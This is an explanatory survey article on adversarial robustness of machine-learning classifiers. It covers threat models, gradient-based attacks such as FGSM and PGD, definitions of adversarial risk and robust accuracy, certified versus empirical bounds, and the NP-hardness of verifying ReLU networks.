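# Adversarial robustness: its definition as worst-case performance and the difficulty of measuring it

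## Adversarial examples and threat models

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input that causes such a failure while the adversary keeps to a stated set of rules, called the threat model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one, but spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and language models have the same weakness. Ordinary accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on a few thousand test inputs and counting the mistakes. Robustness is harder to measure because it depends on the worst input in a set too large to test one by one, and this causes most of the field's difficulties.

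### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer, using parameters called weights, and produces one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write F(x)ᵢ for the softmax score of label i on input x. The classifier returns the label with the highest score, C(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ.

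The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the correct label, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. These rates form the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

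An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass gives, for every pixel at once, how much the loss would change if that pixel were slightly brighter or darker.

### From spam filters to pandas

Adversarial examples were studied before they became well known in image recognition. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable.

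Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) introduced gradient-based attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but deleting them tends to corrupt the file, so the researchers allowed their attack only to raise the counts. Against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. The attack did nearly as well when the adversary had no access to the detector's internals and trained a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

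Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that tiny changes to an image could make deep image classifiers mislabel it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give a chosen wrong label to x + r, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximation, which produced adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified a whole set of randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" after they were altered, though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

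On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail every time on much smaller, deliberately chosen changes. This makes average accuracy over nearby inputs a poor measure of worst-case performance.

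The picture that most people know is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the network's scale, GoogLeNet classified the panda as a "gibbon". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the network's confidence in that answer as 99.3%. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which argues the claim in its title, still uses a panda to introduce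 it.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Take a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for a digit of 784 pixels and by 270 for a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels, which has 270,000 inputs, assuming the weights stay the same size. On this account, deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

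### How large is a small change?

An attack that turns a 3 into a real 7 proves nothing, since "7" is now the right answer. Some rule has to keep the true label fixed, and the usual one limits the distance between the original input and the altered one. Three distances dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels changed at all, by however much. A grey image of only four pixels, with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, is enough to show how they differ:

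| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 0.1 brighter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| One pixel 0.2 brighter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first, and an ℓ0 limit of one pixel allows only the second.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the adversary may change an input. For colour images, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to give a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary can therefore move each value by up to eight steps, so a stored 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. It can change every value in the image at once, each in its own direction. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, using the full budget everywhere gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74,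 so the same number sets a different limit in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

Whether a budget is small also depends on the images, and three datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST consists of grey 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that each pixel there is practically either ink or no ink, so people can easily read the altered digits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Much smaller changes can suffice on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner made a network err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary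 can turn any image into the same grey square by moving every pixel to exactly 0.5, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

None of these distances matches human perception closely. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance even though a viewer sees no difference, while faint noise on a smooth, clear surface is easy to see but produces a small one. Carlini and colleagues accept that real attackers rarely keep within limits on these distances, known as ℓp limits, but defend them as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails within such a small, well-defined set of changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, though passing gives no assurance about changes outside the set.

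### Stating the threat model

A distance and a budget specify only part of what an adversary may do. A full threat model gives the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A defence is any change to a model or system that is meant to make it more robust, and its claim of robustness applies under a particular threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider stating the threat model a condition of doing science. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an unconstrained adversary could flip bits in the network's weights. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, defeating it with a larger change may reveal something useful about the system but does not break the defence.

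Adversaries' goals are mainly of two kinds, targeted and untargeted. In a targeted attack the adversary wants one particular wrong label, and in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier for the adversary and so harder to defend against, which makes success rates for the two kinds not comparable. On ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, an untargeted attack may succeed by getting one terrier mistaken for another. Biggio and Roli note that the older security literature uses "targeted" differently, for attacks on a particular user or set of samples, regardless of the wrong label. For malware, the direction of the error matters because an attacker gains a lot by passing off a malicious file as harmless but may gain nothing from the reverse.

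The adversary's capabilities are what it can change and by how much. Most attacks in this literature happen at test time, against a trained model, while tampering with the training data is studied separately as poisoning. An ℓp budget is one way to limit the changes, but it suits malware poorly, because the attacker can change the program by any amount as long as it still does its damage.

An adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know everything about the model and the defence, including the weights, to black-box access, where they can only submit inputs and see outputs. There are many grades in between, since some systems return full probabilities and others only a label, and some limit the number of queries. Biggio and Roli doubt that an adversary ever has zero knowledge, because anyone attacking an image classifier at least knows that it takes pixels and roughly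 what sort of pictures it was trained on. The PDF experiment also showed that a substitute model trained on a hundred files can make up for much of the inside knowledge an adversary lacks.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take white-box attacks. Mucsányi and colleagues find them rather unrealistic, because companies keep their weights private and an intruder who can edit images on their way to the model might as well edit the answer. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, supports taking them seriously. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a key. In practice, designs leak and people work them out. There is also a logical argument, which seems to me harder to answer than the practical one. Robustness against an adversary with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse.

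The principle does allow a defender some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, as an encryption key is, and that an adversary be unable to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws anew for each input meet both conditions, provided that the adversary knows the distribution they come from. A fixed random vector added to every output of the network fails the second condition, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector.

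### Adaptive attacks

If the adversary knows the defence, the evaluator has to use that knowledge when testing it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Running existing attacks with their standard settings yields weak evidence, because those attacks were tuned on earlier models. When such an attack fails on a new defence, the adversarial examples may be gone, or the attack's search method may be unsuited to finding them.

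The PDF experiments include an early case of the second kind. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero and an attack that follows it stops after a few steps (this kind of effect was later called gradient masking). They then added a term to the attack's objective to pull each malicious file towards known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction again, and many more files got past the same networks.

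For this reason, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an adversary who is unaware of the defence. Withstanding such an adversary is the bare minimum for a defence. Carlini and Wagner included this test in a 2017 paper only to show that some defences failed even there. They later regretted not stating that purpose explicitly and discouraged others from citing the paper to justify the setting.

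### Three reasons to study robustness

The right threat model depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons to evaluate robustness, of which security is the most obvious. People have an incentive to get spam past filters, malware past scanners and advertisements past ad-blockers. A security evaluation should describe a realistic attacker, with a motive and plausible access. It can reasonably assume, for example, that a spammer cannot see the filter's weights. Road signs altered to mislead self-driving cars are a common example in the literature, though Carlini and colleagues suspect that few real adversaries would profit from them.

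Reliability is a reason to study adversarial examples even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a search that deliberately looks for failures has a far better chance. Here the adversary is a testing tool, so the objection that no real attacker would have white-box access no longer applies. The threat model must instead cover the range of conditions that the system could meet in use, which for a car's vision system is much broader than small changes in pixel brightness.

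The remaining reason is scientific. Some classifiers match or exceed people on ordinary test images but do no better than random guessing after changes that people barely notice, which suggests that classifiers and people reach their answers in different ways. Testing this difference requires changes that don't affect people's answers. Researchers should verify this with human subjects, since people who see an image only briefly appear to be vulnerable to some adversarial examples too.

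The perturbation set and the adversary's access depend on the purpose. All three purposes require a strong attack, because each calls for an estimate of the most damage the stated adversary could do.

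## Robustness defined as worst-case loss

Ordinary testing measures an average. If f is the model and L its loss, the quantity of interest is the risk, E[L(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is a random input with its correct label and E is the average over all the inputs that the model may meet. Researchers estimate it by averaging the loss over a test set. Adversarial risk keeps the average but lets the adversary replace each input first:

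adversarial risk = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The perturbation set S(x) contains every input that the threat model allows the adversary to substitute for x. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, these are the inputs within ℓ∞ distance ε of x. The maximum is the highest loss on any input in this set. Every input in the set keeps the original input's label y, a choice some researchers dispute.

Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary sees each input and can choose a different change for it. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to use the same change for every input. But the adversary can't choose which input to start from, because the average runs over all of them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the result is an expectation over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. A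 model that fails on only 2% of pictures scores well, but an attacker who is free to start from any picture will pick one from that 2%.

### Robust accuracy

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its maximum over S(x) is 1 as soon as a single member of the set gets a wrong label, and 0 only if the classifier labels every member correctly. Averaging these ones and zeros gives the share of inputs on which the adversary can cause an error. Robust accuracy is the rest:

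robust accuracy = P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ]

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls the same quantity astuteness. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because x belongs to S(x). It also cannot rise when the perturbation set grows, because a larger set only gives the adversary more options. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a paper reports higher accuracy against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one, its evaluation is incomplete.

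Training needs a smoother loss than 0-1, and cross-entropy is one that still bounds robust accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct label a score above one half must return that label, and a score of one half corresponds to a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in S(x) is below 0.69, the set therefore contains no errors. Since every vulnerable input has a highest loss of at least 0.69, an adversarial risk of 0.07 means that at most about a tenth of inputs are vulnerable.

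### Distance to the nearest error

The other common measure needs no budget in advance. Carlini and colleagues write it as

E[ min over x′ in A(x, y) of D(x, x′) ]

where D is a distance and A(x, y) contains every input that the model labels as something other than y. For a targeted attack, A contains only the inputs that receive the adversary's chosen label. An input that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

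Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose nearest error lies further away than ε. Plotting it for every ε gives a falling curve that links the two measures. The curve starts at clean accuracy, it crosses 50% at the median distance, and the area under it equals the mean distance. Two invented models with five test inputs each show how much a single number can hide:

| | Distance from each input to its nearest error | Mean distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
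|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.04 | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | 0.04 | 20% | 20% |

The two models have the same mean distance, even though B gets four of the five unmodified inputs wrong. At a budget of 0.15 the ranking reverses, because B still has one input that withstands every allowed change and A has none. A robust accuracy therefore means little without its ε, and a curve of robust accuracy against ε is more informative than either the mean distance or the accuracy at a single ε.

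### A linear classifier worked in full

The worst case for a linear classifier can be computed by hand. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier returns the sign of w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight and b is a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right.

The adversary adds a change δᵢ of at most ε in either direction to each input xᵢ. This changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the adversary can minimise the terms separately. The lowest value of a term is −ε|wᵢ|, which the adversary gets by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

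worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The classifier withstands every allowed change if this number is positive and fails if it is negative.

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the adversary can shift the margin by about 0.96, assuming that no pixel value is close enough to 0 or 1 to limit the change. The worst-case attack lowers a margin of 0.5 to −0.46, so the image is misclassified. Its nearest error is 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016 away, or slightly more than four of the 255 colour steps. The logistic regression loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.47 before the attack to 0.95 at the worst point.

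If a coin flip, rather than an adversary, decides whether each input moves up or down by the full ε, the 3,072 terms mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Here that is about 0.017, roughly a 55th of what the adversary achieves with changes of the same size. To push the margin below zero, the sum would have to fall almost 29 standard deviations from its mean. About 76% of the coin flips would have to lower the margin, while chance gives 50%, plus or minus about 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, puts the probability of this below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹. No feasible number of random trials would reveal that the image is vulnerable, even though the adversary succeeds every time.

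The effect is just as visible on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, which finds the exact worst case for this kind of model, raised the error rate to 99%. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) agrees that no ℓ∞ attack on a linear model is stronger, but adds that following the actual gradient instead of just its sign causes nearly as many errors with less distortion. Even for a linear model, then, which attack looks best depends on how distance is measured. The paper also rejects the wider theory that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The calculation above holds whether or not that theory is right, because it concerns a model that is linear by construction.

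### The same definition used for training

A defender who cares about adversarial risk can train the model to reduce it. For the linear classifier, this only means replacing the ordinary margin in the training loss with the worst-case margin. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the result with L1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. In adversarial training, the ‖w‖₁ penalty is part of the margin inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the model classifies the training examples with a wide margin, whereas L1 regularization keeps shrinking the weights.

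For networks in general, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for all the model's weights and S for the allowed changes. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point that the attack has found. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and use theirs to bring attacks and defences into one framework. The fast gradient sign method becomes a one-step attempt at the inner problem and projected gradient descent (PGD) a better one with many steps.

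Mądry and colleagues also stress that if the loss is small at every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee requires the true inner maximum, however, and PGD only finds a point where the loss is high. They restarted the search many times and kept arriving at similar losses, which they took as evidence that the method works well, while conceding that isolated points with a much larger loss might exist. After training, their best networks scored more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. A weaker attack in the inner loop would lower the measured training loss without necessarily making the model more robust.

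Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST that training with random noise was a poor substitute for the computationally demanding inner search. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of their fast gradient sign examples. Training with a random +ε or −ε at every pixel gave an error of 86.2%, and training with noise spread evenly between those limits gave 90.4%. Training on the adversarial examples themselves reduced the error to 17.9%. The linear calculation explains the difference, because noise with a mean of zero has no average effect in any given direction, so the network rarely trains on a change it can learn much from.

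### Average cases and probabilistic robustness

The number of trials limits how rare a fault random testing can reliably detect. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a billion random situations. A million trials without a failure support the claim that random situations cause failures less often than about three times in a million, but this doesn't show how the system would perform against an adversary, who does not choose situations at random.

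Some researchers nevertheless consider the worst case too strict. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that a few rare changes cause most of the loss in clean accuracy that usually comes with worst-case training. They propose counting an input as a failure only if the probability of a wrong label, under a chosen distribution of changes, exceeds a tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and a uniform distribution, the classifier has to be right on at least 99% of the perturbation set by volume. Lowering ρ makes the requirement stricter, though even ρ = 0 allows errors that occupy no volume, such as isolated points.

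Robey and colleagues prove that in certain high-dimensional settings, meeting the weaker requirement does not reduce clean accuracy, whereas worst-case robustness does. They also show that it needs no more training data than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount for some problems. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when models were tested on whether they withstood 99% of the changes in each ℓ∞ ball.

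Whether that is a good trade depends on where the changes come from. Probabilistic robustness may well be the more relevant quantity for sensor noise or bad weather, but it offers very little defence against someone who can compute gradients. The linear classifier passes the probabilistic test on the image with a margin of 0.5 at any tolerance down to 1 in 10¹⁷⁹, yet the adversary still defeats it with one calculation.

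Training methods can also affect worst-case robustness and robustness to random changes differently. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets by the probability that a model answers correctly when an input is randomly changed. In most cases, training against adversarial examples improved this probability more than methods designed to improve it, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unmodified inputs and generalised better from training data to test data, but were less robust in the worst case. A developer therefore has a reason to use them only when the model needs to tolerate noise but not attacks.

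### Which label counts as correct

The formula for adversarial risk compares the model's answer at x′ with the label of the original x. That is one of three possibilities, which Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, set side by side. Writing c(x) for the true label of an input x, an altered input x′ may count as an adversarial example under any of these conditions:

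| Name | Condition | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The model changes its answer |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer differs from the original's true label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the altered input |

The three conditions agree if the model classified x correctly and the change does not alter the true label. Most image experiments assume both. When either assumption fails, the conditions can give very different results. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" is perfectly robust by the prediction-change condition, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, is only 10%.

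Diochnos and colleagues give a subtler case, in which inputs are random strings of bits and distance is the number of bits that the adversary flips. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" only when ten particular bits are all 1, and that the trained model answers "yes" only when those ten and ninety others are all 1. The model is right on 99.9% of strings, because both the true answer and the model's answer are nearly always "no". To make the model output "yes", the adversary has to flip every 0 among those hundred bits, about 50 on average. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions therefore both make the model look very robust. But an adversary who flips only the 0s among the first ten, about five on average, changes the true answer to "yes" while the model still answers "no". The nearest mistake under the error-region condition is therefore about a tenth as far away as under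 the other two.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region condition because only it guarantees that the model is wrong. It also gives a perfect classifier an adversarial risk of zero, as it should. The corrupted-instance condition can penalise a perfect classifier for correctly changing its answer when the adversary turns a 3 into a real 7. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), which calls error-region risk "exact in the ball", notes that robustness in the corrupted-instance sense can conflict with ordinary accuracy.

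The error-region condition usually cannot be measured because nobody has labels for the altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes. That paper, like most experiments, uses the corrupted-instance condition instead. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes a compromise in which a change counts as adversarial only if it alters the model's answer but not that of a reference classifier, which for photographs could be a person. This removes the penalty for following a real change of label, but someone still has to supply the reference's answers. Researchers usually avoid this problem by keeping ε small enough that the true label cannot change, which makes the whole definition depend on the choice of ε.

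### When the perturbation set crosses a real boundary

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in each of four datasets. It is 0.212 in the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.094 in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, once three faulty images out of 73,257 are excluded. Both distances are more than twice the usual perturbation budget of 0.031, so the ℓ∞ balls of that radius around images of different classes do not overlap in either dataset.

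From this they derive a theorem that if the classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, where a class means every input that could belong to it. An adversary who moves an image by at most r leaves it within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, no closer than r to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that nothing in these datasets forces a choice between accuracy and robustness, and they attribute the accuracy that robust networks lose to current training methods. They acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distributions. The theorem also shows only that the classifier exists, not how to train it.

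Even when images from different classes remain distinct within the perturbation budget, a small change can make the original label wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter what people see but not the model's answer. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program found the most similar training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to build an altered image within the budget. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. At ε = 0.3, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images. At ε = 0.4, they did so for 37 of the program's images and for 88% of the images that one of the researchers edited by hand.

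Distances between the images in a dataset can't establish that every image within a ball keeps its label. MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, yet people changed their minds about the labels of a fifth of the altered digits. MNIST contains centred and tidied digits, and it happened not to include these altered ones, which were legible digits of another class.

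The consequences extend to models with proven robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered images, it returned the original label 96% of the time, broadly in line with the proof, but it agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, agreement was 12%, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but it showed only that the model would keep the original label, even where people no longer thought that label was right.

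Robust training can make this worse. On images altered at ε = 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD at the same ε never did. Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a better distance will not remove the problem entirely. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would make nearest-neighbour classification perfect, so constructing one is as hard as solving the original task. With any cruder distance, a small ε excludes harmless changes that the model should withstand, and a large ε includes changes that should alter its answer.

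How much this affects a result depends on the dataset and budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images reliably misled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The common budget of 8/255 is well below both. MNIST scores at budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are less trustworthy, because the definition begins to count wrong answers as correct at that size.

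### Whether ℓp budgets describe real attackers

Even a budget that never changes a label may have little to do with security. Under the standard rules, an attacker receives a random input and may change it only within an ℓp budget. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, from changes that no one can distinguish from the original to inputs with no restriction, and looked for a real system to match each case. They found a convincing example for every case except the indistinguishable change, which is the closest to the standard rules.

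Most of the real attackers they describe have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past an automatic detector, because the viewers want the fight and don't mind a visible alteration. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone by holding it up to a photograph of its owner has no reason to keep any change small. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking a stop sign over is easier than altering it, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They doubt that making a detector resist tiny changes would be an improvement if it then handled ordinary signs worse.

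They criticize only papers that claim to improve security, not other reasons for studying small changes. Carlini and colleagues' case for ℓp limits as a minimum test is a partial reply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise call robustness within such limits necessary but not sufficient, and consider even this simplified problem largely unsolved. They value these limits partly because they let researchers compare different methods, which research on language models mostly no longer allows.

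Robustness within the ℓp set is necessary for robustness against a real attacker if that attacker can make every change in the set, because a model that fails inside the set then also fails against the attacker. This holds for someone who uploads an image file and controls every pixel. It need not hold for someone with a can of paint, who cannot adjust each pixel that a moving camera will record, or for a malware author whose program has to keep working. Carlini and colleagues say ℓp robustness is "almost certainly" necessary, but for such attackers the claim rests on experience with fragile models rather than on logic. A high ℓp score does not answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection, because the boxing pirate never intended to stay within the ℓp budget.

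### Bounds from both sides

Once the threat model and the meaning of an error are settled, robust accuracy is a definite number, and in principle a computer could find it by trying everything. For a CIFAR-10 image stored in 8 bits per colour value, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values. That makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images for a single test input. Researchers therefore approach the number from two directions:

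certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that the model makes no error anywhere in the perturbation set. These inputs are all robust, but others may be robust without anyone being able to prove it, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks. It is an upper bound, because a successful attack shows that an input is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed an error.

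Suppose a model correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 unmodified test images, for a clean accuracy of 94%. An attack causes errors on 390 of the 940, leaving 550, and a proof guarantees that no allowed perturbation can cause an error on 410 of those. Robust accuracy on this test set is therefore between 41% and 55%, because the status of the other 140 images is unknown. Without any change to the model, a better attack might cause errors on 60 of the 140 and lower the upper bound to 49%, or a better proof might cover 60 of them and raise the lower bound to 47%.

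The inequality requires the same model, test inputs and perturbation set on both sides, valid proofs, and attacks that use only allowed perturbations. It also holds for distances, since any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error and a certificate gives a lower bound. For the linear classifier the two bounds are equal, because one formula gives both the strongest attack and the proof that no stronger one exists. Deep networks have no such formula, and the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 is an empirical upper bound that a stronger attack could lower. Gilmer and colleagues describe published robustness scores as potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction", since a defender wants a lower bound on robustness and a failed attack can only give an upper bound.

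## What can be proved: hardness results and certified bounds

The worst case of a linear classifier is easy to find because the adversary can choose the change to each pixel independently. Most image networks remove this independence with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of many inputs. The ReLU is active when z is positive. This depends on all the inputs together, so the most damaging change to one pixel depends on what the adversary does to the rest.

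For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a single linear function. Finding its highest value over an ℓ∞ ball is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. PGD climbs from its starting point instead of checking every pattern, so it may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

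### A logic puzzle written as a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network's output meet given linear conditions. This problem covers the search for an adversarial example. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But a method that always found a solution in polynomial time would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. If they are right, no method can be fast on every ReLU network.

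The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false, and clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three entries. The task is to find values that make every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

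y = 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If A and B are 0 and C is 1, all three entries of the example clause are 0 and y is 0. If at least one entry is 1, y is exactly 1. The network adds up y over all m clauses, so the total reaches m only when every clause is true. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true entries would add 3 to the total and could make up for two false clauses.

An adversary can also submit fractions. With every input at 0.5, each clause's entries add up to 1.5, so every y is 1 whatever the puzzle. The network therefore needs a penalty for fractions, and one that works is

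0.5 − relu(0.5 − x) − relu(x − 0.5)

This penalty is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. After the network subtracts the penalty for every input, its highest output is m if the puzzle has a solution and less than m if it has none. A fast way to compute this maximum would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The allowed inputs, all between 0 and 1, form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5, so this is the same kind of maximum as the one in the definition of adversarial risk.

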